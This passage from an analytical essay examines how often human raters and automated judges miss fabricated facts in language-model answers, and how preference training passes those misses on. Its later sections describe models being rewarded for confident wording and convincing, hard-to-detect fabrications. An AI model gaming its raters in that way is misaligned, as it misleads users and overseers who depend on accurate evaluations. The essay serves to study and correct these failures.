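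The researchers also recorded electrical activity at the scalp. Incorrect words that participants caught produced a stronger response, within about a quarter of a second, than accurate words or missed errors. Zhu and colleagues conclude that missed errors did not trigger the brain's usual checking process. Each person missed only about seven errors, so the recordings for these are noisy. A lapse in attention could also explain both the weak response and the wrong verdict. If the conclusion is right, raters can't rely on a feeling of doubt to know when to check.

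Raters usually have no image to compare an answer with, and Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment closer to that situation in *Catch Me if You Search*. The researchers had language models write three answers to each of 54 general questions: one accurate, one with a minor hallucination and one with a major hallucination. Each of the 560 participants rated nine answers for accuracy and said how confident they were in each rating. The table shows the average scores, on scales from 1 to 5, of the 191 participants who saw no search results.

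| | Accurate answer | Minor hallucination | Major hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated accuracy | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Confidence in own rating | 3.91 | 3.53 | 3.74 |

Minor hallucinations lowered an answer's average score by only a third of a point, and answers with major ones still scored in the middle of the scale. We can't tell from these averages how often raters noticed the hallucinations, because a score of 3.66 could mean that most raters chose 4, or that some chose 5 and others 2.

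Rated accuracy dropped by about 0.46 standard deviations for minor hallucinations and 1.2 for major ones. In lie detection, Bond and DePaulo found an average difference of 0.34 standard deviations between lies and truths when people rated them on scales. This rough comparison suggests that minor hallucinations were not much easier to spot than lies, though such figures also depend on how many statements each person rates.

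Participants were least confident when they rated minor hallucinations, so they may have sensed that something was wrong without knowing what. Trying harder may not be enough to find the error. Among all 560 participants, those who said they enjoy difficult thinking gave lower accuracy scores to major hallucinations but not to minor ones, yet they were more confident in their ratings of every kind of answer.

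The researchers had instructed the models to write the false answers, so real fabrications could be harder or easier to spot. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, criticise this method for producing errors unlike those in ordinary conversations. Marín found some support for this concern. A simple measure of text similarity picked out the true answer in 88% to 97% of pairs in one widely used test set, where ChatGPT had written the false answers on instruction, but in only 69% to 78% when a person had made them up from memory. However, the measure did about as badly, at 73% to 76%, when a newer model wrote false answers on instruction, so the instruction alone doesn't make errors easy to find.

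An earlier experiment, Nahar, Seo and colleagues' *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), found the same order, with accurate answers seeming the most truthful and major hallucinations the least. Warning raters that the answers might be inaccurate improved their detection of hallucinations without significantly lowering the perceived truthfulness of accurate answers. This is encouraging, since Paulhus's over-claiming experiments left open whether a warning would just make raters more suspicious of everything. A small rise in false alarms is still possible, because a real effect can be too small to reach statistical significance.

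### Experts and lay readers

Experts should notice more errors in their subject without looking anything up. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, computer engineering students most often reported hallucinations in answers about coding and other technical topics, which they knew well. But they may also have asked more questions about these topics, so the reports don't show how much their knowledge helped.

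*For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who edits the draft notes from her own consultation can compare them with her memory, much as the participants in the image experiment could. A rater with the same medical training but no knowledge of the consultation would probably catch fewer errors. The review adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing.

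An expert who recognises that a model wrote an answer still has to check whether it is accurate. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test in which 49 health professionals evaluated 20 replies to patients, half by GPT-3.5 and half by doctors. They correctly identified 73% of the model's replies and 50% of the doctors', but their accuracy ratings for the two sets of replies did not differ significantly.

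Expertise also helps little if the expert doesn't check the answer. Nahar and colleagues mention lawyers in New York and Texas who got into trouble for citing court cases that language models had invented. Lawyers can look up a case more easily than most people can, so they more likely failed to check than lacked the skill to. We can't tell from these incidents how common the problem is, because lawyers who catch an invented case before filing don't make the news.

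Data on how often people detect invented references, or false details in legal and news text, are hard to find. So it is unclear how much a developer would gain by replacing lay raters with experts who have no more time to check.

### Why people remember the clumsy errors

Surveys of users can make fabrications look easier to recognise than they are. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who used language models, 68% said they had encountered hallucinations. Of those, 58% named poor content quality as the main sign, and 5% mentioned intuition or common sense.

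People can only describe the fabrications they noticed, so this result doesn't show that most fabrications are of poor quality. Suppose users in the worked example meet 100 clumsy fabrications and 100 convincing ones. They catch 68 of the clumsy ones and 20 of the convincing ones, so 77% of the fabrications they could report to a researcher are clumsy. The survey would miss the other 112, of which 80 are convincing.

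Fourteen percent of respondents were unsure whether they had encountered hallucinations, and one of them wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". The 18% who said they had never encountered one may have been right, or may have believed the ones they saw.

Convincing fabrications may escape checks because many people check answers selectively. In the survey, 51% of respondents said they did this, 38% said they always checked and 11% said they never did. One person checked only "if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me", which would miss fabrications that seem right. The 38% may be too high, since some people who claimed to check everything also admitted relying on a model's summaries uncritically. Ryser and colleagues cite another survey in which only 27% of users in Germany checked AI-generated content.

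The same bias affects which kinds of fabrication seem common. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* found that students mostly reported invented citations and invented information, but warns that this probably reflects what students can detect. A reader can expose an invented citation by searching for its title, but may never notice a slightly wrong percentage cited from a real report.

Rating forms can fail to distinguish accurate answers from those whose errors went unnoticed. The form in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) includes the question "Did you notice any incorrect content, flaws or gaps". An evaluator who missed an error can truthfully answer "no", and a developer might then wrongly count the AI's answer as accurate.

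### Agreement without accuracy

Developers often give the same answers to several raters and use their agreement as a sign of quality. A common measure is kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Ren and colleagues had three trained annotators mark hallucinations in 200 real conversations. The annotators' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.591, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance would produce. If hallucinations were as common in these conversations as in the full set of 400, where they appeared in 31.4% of the answers, this kappa corresponds to agreement on about 82% of the verdicts, compared with 57% by chance.

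The researchers take this agreement as evidence that the task is well defined and feasible. That seems reasonable, since annotators who found the instructions confusing would probably have agreed less. But the kappa doesn't measure how many hallucinations all three annotators missed. The lead annotator settled disagreements, and a single annotator marked the other 200 conversations, so the final labels include any mistakes the annotators shared.

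Raters who all use the same cue can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and every rater rejects the answers that are badly written and accepts the rest. If 40 of the wrong answers and 80 of the right ones are badly written, all the raters reject the same 120 answers. Kappa is 1, but the raters catch 20% of the wrong answers and reject 10% of the right ones.

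Shared cues also limit what a developer gains by adding raters. If each of three raters catches 40% of fabrications and their misses are independent, 78% of fabrications will be caught by at least one rater (1 − 0.6³). If the raters all rely on the same cue and so catch the same fabrications, the figure stays at 40%. Even with independent misses, a majority vote catches only 35%, fewer than a single rater, because at least two of the three have to catch the same fabrication.

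Disagreement among raters can be useful, because one rater may have checked an answer that the others only found plausible. A developer who discards that rater's verdict for being in the minority will get higher agreement but detect fewer errors.

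## Helping raters check, and correcting for what they miss

To check a detail, a rater has to find a source, read it and decide whether it supports the detail. Developers can make this work easier or automate part of it. They can also estimate how many errors raters miss.

### One claim at a time

A single verdict on a whole answer lets a rater skip most of its details. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had people judge every detail separately. They asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people. Freelancers split each biography into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, by correcting a draft that a language model had prepared. A second group compared each fact with English Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant. The score of an answer is

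FActScore = supported facts / all facts in the answer

The invented sentence about Storyhouse's customers would split into at least five facts: the survey took place in 2019, Margaret Lau ran it, she is a retail analyst, 62% of customers came for the novels, and the journal published the result. A form that asks about whole sentences would not be enough, because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

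Splitting an answer into separate facts should make raters more likely to check any given detail, since they have to mark each one. We don't know how much it raises the detection rate, because Min and colleagues did not compare these raters with others who judged whole answers. It is also expensive. The biographies contained 26 to 41 facts on average, and marking one biography cost about $4, while Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for a pair of answers.

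The freelancers also made some errors. The researchers rechecked 30 facts from PerplexityAI, a system with web search, that freelancers had marked as not supported. Three of the marks were wrong, typically because the detail was missing from the person's own Wikipedia page. Another five concerned subjective statements that nobody could settle by looking them up. A model can also raise its score just by stating fewer facts.

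### Handing the search to software

Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which a language model checks whether each fact is supported. The table gives each system's average score under each method of judging the facts.

| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers using Wikipedia | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| ChatGPT from memory | 82.1% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
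| ChatGPT with passages from Wikipedia | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |

When ChatGPT judged from memory, it approved far too many facts and ranked the most accurate system last. *SAGE* (2025) reports a similar result for GPT-3.5, which rated 81% of its own answers to one set of questions as correct without search and 64% with it, while a comparison with reference answers gave 63%. Retrieved evidence evidently makes a large difference to a model's judgments, but the overall score can be accurate even when individual verdicts are wrong. Most of ChatGPT's remaining mistakes in the biography test were unsupported facts that it marked as supported.

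Google DeepMind's SAFE, published in 2024, checks answers against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. A language model splits the answer into facts, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, and drops those irrelevant to the question. It then runs several searches on each remaining fact and decides whether the results support it.

According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE agreed with human raters on 72% of roughly 16,000 facts and cost about a twentieth as much. The researchers relabelled a sample of 100 disagreements themselves, with access to Google Search, and found SAFE right in 76.

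"Superhuman" is too strong a word for this result. The critic Gary Marcus objected that it may only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. *VERISCORE* (2024) also points out that the SAFE researchers tested SAFE only on the biographies from *FActScore*, and the freelancers who marked those had to rely on Wikipedia. SAFE could search the whole web, so some of its wins probably came from better sources rather than better judgement. Nobody reported checking the 72% of facts on which SAFE and the freelancers agreed, where both could have been wrong.

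*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ran a fairer test on 786 facts from biographies. Three people with full internet access judged each fact, and the majority verdict counted as the truth. The researchers compared two existing checkers with their own, BAFE, which checks Wikipedia first and searches Google only for facts that Wikipedia doesn't support.

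| Checker | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, automatic version | 70% | $0.02 | 40 seconds |
| SAFE | 84% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| BAFE | 89% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

BAFE's designers ran the comparison, so BAFE's lead needs independent confirmation. SAFE searched five times per fact but did no better than BAFE, which searched once. Zhao and colleagues saw many duplicate results in SAFE's searches and suspect that the excess text distracted the model.

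### Answers that bring their own evidence

A model can also do the searching before the rater sees the answer. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. The model searched, followed links, scrolled and quoted passages, then wrote an answer from those passages. Raters compared pairs of answers with the quoted passages beside them. The researchers considered the passages crucial, because without them each rater would have had to do difficult and subjective research.

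Raters preferred the best model's answers to those of people using the same browser 56% of the time. Even with the references removed, they preferred the model's answers to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. These figures measure preference, not how many more errors raters caught because they had the passages. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of the model's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative.

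*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, a system in which software confirms that a quotation appears word for word in the source, and a human rater decides whether the quotation supports the answer. GopherCite can also decline to answer when the reward model gives its answer a low score.

GopherCite's software would reject a quotation from the invented *Journal of Asian Bookselling* because there would be no document to match it against, but it would accept a real sentence from an unreliable website. Raters also judge whether a passage supports a claim, rather than whether the claim is true. This is faster, but the model chose the passage, and raters don't see what it left out.

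References are of little use unless someone checks them. Min and colleagues found that 36.0% of the supported sentences in PerplexityAI's biographies carried a citation, as did 37.6% of the unsupported ones, so a rater who trusted sentences because they had citations would have done no better than chance.

### Explanations, critiques and debate

A model can give the rater an argument instead of a source. Si and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023). People who read ChatGPT's explanation of why a claim was true or false were about as accurate as people who read retrieved passages, and they were faster. But they tended to follow the explanation even when it was wrong. Showing people arguments for both sides reduced this overreliance but did not make them significantly more accurate than the passages did.

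Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much an explanation helps raters. A model that invented Margaret Lau's survey might well argue that the survey is credible, so its explanation would fail on exactly the answer where the rater needs it.

A critique points out possible faults for the rater to confirm. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained models to criticise summaries, and found that the critiques helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) did the same for code. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also reported bugs that didn't exist, though people working with it reported fewer imaginary bugs than it did alone. Critiques can therefore raise the false-alarm rate along with the detection rate, so developers have to measure both.

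In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. Khan and colleagues (2024) used questions about stories that the human judges couldn't read. The debaters could quote from the story, and software verified the quotations. Judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the possible answers.

That is a large gain, but the setting was favourable because one of the two answers was always right and a single text settled which. When raters compare two answers about Storyhouse, both may be false, and the raters have no single text that would show a bookshop doesn't exist.

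### What model judges miss now

If models could find factual errors reliably, developers would need human raters much less, but early results were poor. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, had a person plant false information in 54 good answers to questions mostly about Korean culture. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then rated the answers and explained their ratings, but each mentioned the planted error in only nine cases. Of the 34 errors that changed just a word or so, GPT-4o mentioned one and Claude none.

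Both judges did better when they saw the altered answer next to the original, finding 26 and 32 of the errors. They also gave made-up reasons for their choice in 13 and 16 cases. Two reward models gave the altered answer the higher score more often than the original. Raters and judges seldom see two answers that differ in a single detail, so the paired results probably overstate how well they would do in ordinary use.

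Ren and colleagues tested how well six open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, detect errors that occur in real conversations. The models judged 800 answers, of which 251 (31.4%) contained a hallucination. The published precision and recall imply the following rates for four of the models.

| Model judge | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 72% | 28% | 42% |
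| Qwen3 32B | 65% | 17% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% | 16% | 25% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 8% | 14% |

One judge would have reported three times the error rate of another on the same answers. Qwen3 missed a third of the wrong answers but flagged about as many correct ones by mistake, so its total was almost exactly right. A majority vote among the judges did no better than the best single judge, which suggests that they tended to make the same mistakes. The models had no search tool, and more than a third of the errors were failures to follow the request or contradictions within the conversation, not false facts.

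Results from specialised fields are no better. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading model judges were 52% accurate on answers to mental health questions. People also found the task hard, with an average F1 of 0.54. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are right, and 1 is perfect. The nine licensed providers averaged 0.43 and the 15 members of the public 0.67, but these groups are too small to show that experts are worse. The averages exclude annotators who scored below 0.2, some of whom did so only because they had not encountered any errors.

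Hussain and colleagues did better by having a model answer narrower questions, such as how plausible the named entities are and how much hedging an answer contains. A conventional classifier, trained on human labels to weigh the results, reached an F1 of 0.72. The title of the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* summarizes the outcome of a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims.

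*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most recent check of a search-based judge, VeriScore. This checker, introduced in *VERISCORE*, extracts only verifiable claims and compares each with ten search results. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed with each other on 78% of the claims, and VeriScore agreed with their consensus on 84%.

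Where the two researchers agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. In a set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, that means it would catch about 96% of the false claims and wrongly reject about 27% of the true ones. It rejects a true claim whenever its search finds no support. Human raters tend to make the opposite mistake and let errors through.

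Software could therefore pass the claims for which it finds support and leave the rest for people to check. If 200 of 1,000 claims were unsupported, then at the rates above the software would send people about 192 of the unsupported claims and 216 of the supported ones. People would check about 408 claims instead of 1,000, but the software would pass about 8 unsupported ones.

Each of these figures holds only for the setup that produced it. Amatya and colleagues found that two runs of VeriScore on the same answer produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered the scores of systems that wrote long answers by about 20 percentage points. VeriScore also gives credit for true remarks that don't address the question, which becomes a problem when developers use such scores as a training reward. Most of the judges named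 in these tests date from 2024 or 2025. Newer models may well do better, but a developer would have to measure that.

### What the form can do

For each claim listed on a form, raters can mark whether a source supports it, a source contradicts it, or they could not verify it. This item-specific question gives raters who tend to agree no statement to agree with.

Letting raters answer "can't verify" as a third option changes how the developer should report the result. Suppose raters confirm 720 of 1,000 claims, find 80 false and can't verify 200. If their 800 verdicts are right, the error rate is between 8% (if all the unverified claims are true) and 28% (if all are false, which is how VeriScore counts them). If an expert then investigates 50 of the 200 at random and finds 20 false, the best estimate is that 80 of the 200 are false, which brings the total to 160 false claims, or 16%.

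A form should ask for evidence whichever verdict the rater gives, so that approving a claim is not the quickest way to finish. Requiring written reasons doesn't guarantee careful rating. Son and colleagues required annotators to justify every score, but about 8% of the answers still received two scores more than two points apart on a five-point scale. The researchers traced many of these cases to very short or unusually long rating times.

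Time limits can make the other measures pointless. In *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, Casilli quotes the newspaper's interview with a rater of Google's Gemini models. The rater's limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. The ChatGPT biographies in *FActScore* had about 35 facts in 155 words. At that density, 500 words contain about 112 facts, which leaves eight seconds for each, too little time to search for a source. This is one person's account, and many answers contain fewer facts than a biography does.

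### Paying for honest probabilities

Instead of rewarding raters for agreeing with one another, a developer who knows the truth about some of the answers can pay for accuracy. Under a proper scoring rule, the rater states a probability that the answer is wrong, and earns the most on average by stating what she really believes. One such rule is

payment = £1 × (1 − (q − x)²)

where q is the probability she states, and x is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. If she believes the probability is p, her expected payment in pounds is

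1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on what she reports, and it is smallest when q equals p. A simpler rule, which pays £q if the answer is wrong and £(1 − q) if it is right, rewards exaggeration. The table shows the expected payments for a rater who thinks the Storyhouse answer has a 70% chance of being wrong.

| Stated probability | Proper rule | Simpler rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | £0.75 | £0.50 |
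| 70% | £0.79 | £0.58 |
| 100% | £0.70 | £0.70 |

The formula also shows when searching is worth her time. A search that settles the question raises her expected payment from £0.79 to £1.00. If it takes two minutes and she could earn £13 an hour on other tasks, the search costs her about £0.43, so she would do better to guess. For searching to pay better than guessing, the stake would have to exceed £2.06. If the developer knows the truth about only one answer in ten, and she can't tell which, the stake on those answers would have to be about £21.

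The rule makes honesty worthwhile at any stake, but it makes checking worthwhile only if the developer pays enough. Raters also have to understand the rule, and those who dislike risk may still move their reports towards 50%. A rater who believes a false answer will report a low probability of error and lose money, which gives her the feedback that raters usually lack.

### Estimating the true error rate

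Even with good forms and fair pay, raters will miss errors. A developer can estimate how many by planting some:

1. Collect answers from the model that careful checkers have confirmed as correct.
2. Change a detail in some of them, so that each contains one known error, and leave the others alone.
3. Mix both kinds with the ordinary answers, without telling raters which are which.
4. Count how often raters flag the altered answers, which gives the detection rate, and how often they flag the unaltered ones, which gives the false-alarm rate.

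The flagged rate is d × e + f × (1 − e), as before, and solving for the true error rate e gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose raters flag 8% of the ordinary answers and 2% of the unaltered ones, and catch 30 of 100 planted errors. The estimated error rate is (0.08 − 0.02) / (0.30 − 0.02), or about 21%, more than two and a half times the 8% that raters flagged.

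The estimate is uncertain because it relies on only 100 planted errors. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 22% to 40%, which implies a true error rate between 16% and 30%. With 400 planted errors and the same share caught, the range for the true error rate narrows to between 18% and 25%. The estimate would drop to 15% if the false-alarm rate were 4% instead of 2%. If the detection and false-alarm rates were equal, the formula would divide by zero and give no estimate.

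False alarms matter even more when errors are rare. About 2% of the answers in the mental health data contained a hallucination. In 1,000 such answers, raters who caught 60% of the wrong ones and mistakenly flagged 2% of the right ones would flag 12 of the 20 wrong answers and about 20 of the 980 right ones. An error of one percentage point in the measured false-alarm rate would change the estimated hallucination rate by almost as much as the true rate.

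### Why one correction doesn't fit two models

A developer comparing two models might measure raters' detection rate once and apply it to both. Suppose each model gets 20% of its answers wrong, but one writes cautiously and the other assertively. Suppose also that raters catch 57% of the cautious model's errors and 9% of the assertive model's, the rates implied by Hosking and colleagues' experiment if its raters raised no false alarms.

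| | Cautious model | Assertive model |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 20% | 20% |
| Rate that raters report | 11.4% | 1.8% |
| Corrected with the average detection rate, 33% | 34.5% | 5.5% |
| Corrected with each model's own detection rate | 20% | 20% |

The uncorrected ratings make the assertive model look six times as accurate. Applying the same correction to both models leaves that ratio unchanged, because it divides both numbers by 33%. Only separate measurements for each model show that they are equally accurate. Separate measurements are also needed when comparing two versions of one model, or short and long answers, if raters might find errors easier to see in one than in the other.

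The correction matters most when raters miss most errors, but that is also when it is least precise. If raters catch 9 of 100 errors planted in the assertive model's answers, the 95% interval for its true error rate runs from about 11% to 37%. To get an equally precise estimate for both models, a developer would need to plant far more errors in the assertive model's answers than in the cautious model's.

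### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

The correction assumes that raters catch planted errors as often as natural ones. In the first example, raters caught 30% of the planted errors. If they catch only 15% of the natural ones, the true error rate is 46%, not 21%. If they catch 60%, it is about 10%.

Planted errors may differ from natural ones, as Ren and colleagues warn, but a developer can control their size. In the tests by Son and colleagues, the two model judges together caught a changed word in 1 of 68 chances and a changed paragraph in 10 of 14. The same judge would therefore seem fairly good to a developer who planted large errors and nearly useless to one who planted small errors. The planted errors should have roughly the same mix of sizes as the natural ones.

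Planted errors are harder to match to natural ones by subject, because natural errors are more common on obscure subjects. The share of supported facts in ChatGPT's biographies fell from 80% for the most frequently mentioned people to 16% for the least mentioned. Raters are likely to know little about those rarely mentioned people too. But step 1 of the procedure requires correct answers, which are mostly about familiar subjects, where raters may notice a false detail more easily. Planted errors would then overstate how well raters catch natural ones, and the estimated error rate would be too low.

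Discarding difficult cases has the same effect. Son and colleagues began with 88 altered answers and dropped 34 because human reviewers, judging the altered passages directly, couldn't identify the errors. This suited their purpose, since some of the changes may not have been clear errors. A developer who did the same when measuring raters would remove the most convincing fabrications from the test. If raters caught 30 of the remaining 54 and would have caught none of the others, their detection rate would appear to be 56% instead of 34%. If they also flagged 8% of ordinary answers and had a 2% false alarm rate, the estimated error rate would be 11% instead of 19%. It would be better to keep every planted error that a source contradicts, even if reviewers miss it.

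The surest way to measure raters' detection rate is to check a random sample of natural answers thoroughly and see which errors the raters caught. If 20% of answers are wrong, finding 100 wrong ones takes about 500 answers, or $2,000 at the price of the *FActScore* biographies. That sample also gives the model's error rate to within about 3.5 percentage points, without the raters' help. The developer can then use the detection rate to correct the thousands of cheaper ratings that follow, as long as the answers stay similar. After training the model on those ratings, the developer has to measure the detection rate again, because the model's style may have changed.

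## How preference training passes rating errors on to the model

Training on ratings can reward tone as well as errors that raters miss, because raters judge the same claim differently depending on whether the model states it firmly or hedges.

### The reward for sounding sure

Suppose a claim has probability p of being right, and a model can write it in a confident version (c) or a hedged version (h). Raters like confidence, so the confident version earns a bonus of b points. If the claim is wrong and a rater notices, the answer loses a points. The penalty a and the detection rate d may differ between versions. The average scores, leaving out everything the two versions have in common, are

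confident version = b − (1 − p) × a_c × d_c

hedged version = −(1 − p) × a_h × d_h

Subtracting one from the other gives

advantage of confidence = b − (1 − p) × (a_c × d_c − a_h × d_h)

A form that only asks whether an answer contains an error penalizes both versions equally. With a single penalty a, the formula becomes

advantage of confidence = b + (1 − p) × a × (d_h − d_c)

If confident wording lowers detection, d_h is larger than d_c. Both terms are then positive for any claim that might be wrong, so the confident version always scores higher. Its advantage grows as p falls, so confident wording is rewarded most on the claims most likely to be false.

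In the next table, the bonus is 0.3 points and the penalty is 2 points in both versions. Raters catch 50% of hedged errors and 10% of confident ones, in line with the rough estimates from Hosking and colleagues' experiment on tone.

| Chance that the claim is right | Confident version | Hedged version | Advantage of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.28 | −0.10 | 0.38 |
| 60% | 0.22 | −0.40 | 0.62 |
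| 20% | 0.14 | −0.80 | 0.94 |

If these points are on the Bradley-Terry scale, the 0.62-point advantage means raters would choose the confident version in 65% of comparisons.

The hedged version wins only if raters notice errors often enough and penalize confident errors sufficiently more than hedged ones. For the claim with a 60% chance of being right, the penalty for a confident error would have to exceed 17.5 points, almost nine times the penalty for a hedged one. That threshold would fall to 3.5 points if raters had sources at hand and caught half of the errors in both versions. With a penalty of exactly 3.5 points, the confident version would win for claims with more than a 60% chance of being right, and the hedged version would win for less likely ones. Training on these ratings would reward the model for sounding confident only when a claim is likely enough to be right.

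The formula leaves out false alarms, where raters mark a correct answer as wrong. These probably favour confidence further. If raters make this mistake more often when the wording is cautious, hedging lowers scores even on true claims. Cautious wording therefore lowers scores whether it helps raters find errors or only makes them more suspicious.

An answer can sound confident without words like "certainly". The reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested scored plain openings higher than openings that expressed certainty, so training could make a model sound confident just by teaching it to leave out expressions of doubt.

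### Which fabrications survive training

A similar calculation applies to invented details. Suppose a detail such as Margaret Lau's survey of Storyhouse customers adds *g* points to an answer's score because it looks informative, and a rater who notices the invention deducts *a* points. If *d* is the chance that the rater notices, inventing the detail raises the average score when *g* is greater than *a* × *d*.

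The earlier example used made-up detection rates of 68% for clumsy fabrications and 20% for convincing ones. If each detected fabrication loses 2 points, a clumsy one loses 1.36 points on average and a convincing one loses 0.40. If the fabricated detail earns 1 point, training will discourage clumsy fabrications and encourage convincing ones.

This can look like progress. Suppose a model's answers contain 100 fabrications of each kind, and raters notice 88 of the 200. If training then removes all the clumsy ones, raters notice only 20. The number they report falls by 77%, while the true number falls by 50%.

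Preference training should reduce fabrication when raters can check the details. Consistent with this, OpenAI found in 2022 that training roughly halved made-up information on tasks with a supplied text.

### Reward models and stated confidence

Raters' preference for confident answers can affect the trained model only if the reward model learns it. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested for this bias with RewardBench, a public collection of answer pairs in which one answer is marked as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). They added a random confidence score to each answer, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low.

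When two copies of an answer differed only in their confidence score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, for both chosen and rejected answers. When the chosen answer had a low score and the rejected answer a high one, the reward models picked the rejected answer far more often than when neither answer had a score.

Preferring high confidence is reasonable when an answer is right, but the reward models also preferred it for rejected answers. Some of those may also be right, since an answer can lose a comparison because of its style or length. The reward models had also probably seen few confidence scores in training and may have handled them oddly. Still, a model that states its confidence and trains on these rewards would get a higher reward for stating a confidence of 9 than a 2, whatever its answer.

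The experiment doesn't show where the bias came from. The bias fits what we know about raters, but a reward model could also acquire it from gaps in its training data.

### Does preference training make models surer?

The best test compares a model before and after preference training, as Leng and colleagues did with two publicly available pairs of models. The later version in one pair was trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm OpenAI used in the final step of its 2022 procedure. The other pair used DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains a model directly on chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Each model answered multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and then rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings varied widely before preference training and clustered near the top afterwards.

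This is stronger evidence than the finding by Hosking and colleagues that Llama 2 sounded more assertive than Command. Cohere had trained Command on preference scores too, so both models had learned from human feedback. Only Llama 2's training was on-policy, meaning that the model wrote new answers during training and learned from their scores.

Llama 2 was also far from assertive by default. Without an instruction about tone, it answered the question about sloe gin by warning that making the drink at home might be illegal and advising against trying it without proper knowledge. Safety feedback may have made it this cautious. Hosking and his co-authors call their evidence preliminary and suggest comparing models built on the same base. The before-and-after test comes close to that, but it measured stated confidence instead of tone.

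Leng and colleagues also trained models, starting from versions of Llama 3 and Mistral with about 8 and 7 billion parameters. They conclude that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but in their own results, Llama 3's calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons. These covered six sets of questions, each answered with and without written reasoning.

The calibration error fell mainly because accuracy improved. If a model is overconfident at every level of stated confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On school maths problems answered with reasoning, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9% and its calibration error fell from 43.7 to 25.7 percentage points. By this estimate, its average confidence rose from 98.5% to 99.6%. The same calculation gives a small rise, of 0.2 to 2.3 points, in all 12 comparisons. Ordinary PPO apparently raised this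 model's stated confidence slightly, but there was little room for it to rise.

The effect was much larger when the reward model's bias could affect training directly. In another version of the training, a quarter of the single-turn requests asked the model to state its confidence, and the unrepaired reward model scored the whole answer, including the confidence score. The table shows Llama 3's results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, when it answered without reasoning first. The confidence figures are estimates from the formula above, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

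| Training | Accuracy | Estimated average confidence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 41% | 87% | 0.55 |
| Ordinary PPO | 47% | 89% | 0.54 |
| PPO with confidence requests, biased reward model | 44% | 99% | 0.52 |
| PPO with confidence requests, retrained reward model | 47% | 87% | 0.58 |
| PPO with confidence requests, adjusted reward | 45% | 79% | 0.49 |

The model trained with the biased reward model gave answers with near-certain stated confidence, but more than half of them were wrong. Changing how the reward treated confidence, while keeping the same kind of requests, removed the increase in stated confidence. This is good evidence that a reward model's bias toward high confidence passes to the model it trains.

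### Two attempts to remove the bias

The last two rows of the table come from fixes that Leng and colleagues designed. In the first, PPO-M, they further trained an existing reward model on answers with high and low confidence scores attached, teaching it to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones.

Their other repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model unchanged. Software removes the confidence score from an answer, and the reward model scores what remains. If r is that score, m a running average of recent scores and s the stated confidence from 0 to 1, then

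adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − m) × (s − 0.5)

Suppose the running average is 2. An answer that scores 1 gets 0.2 points if the model stated 90% confidence and 1.8 if it stated 10%. An answer that scores 3 gets 3.8 points at 90% confidence and 2.2 at 10%. High confidence therefore earns more points than low confidence only when the answer scores above the running average.

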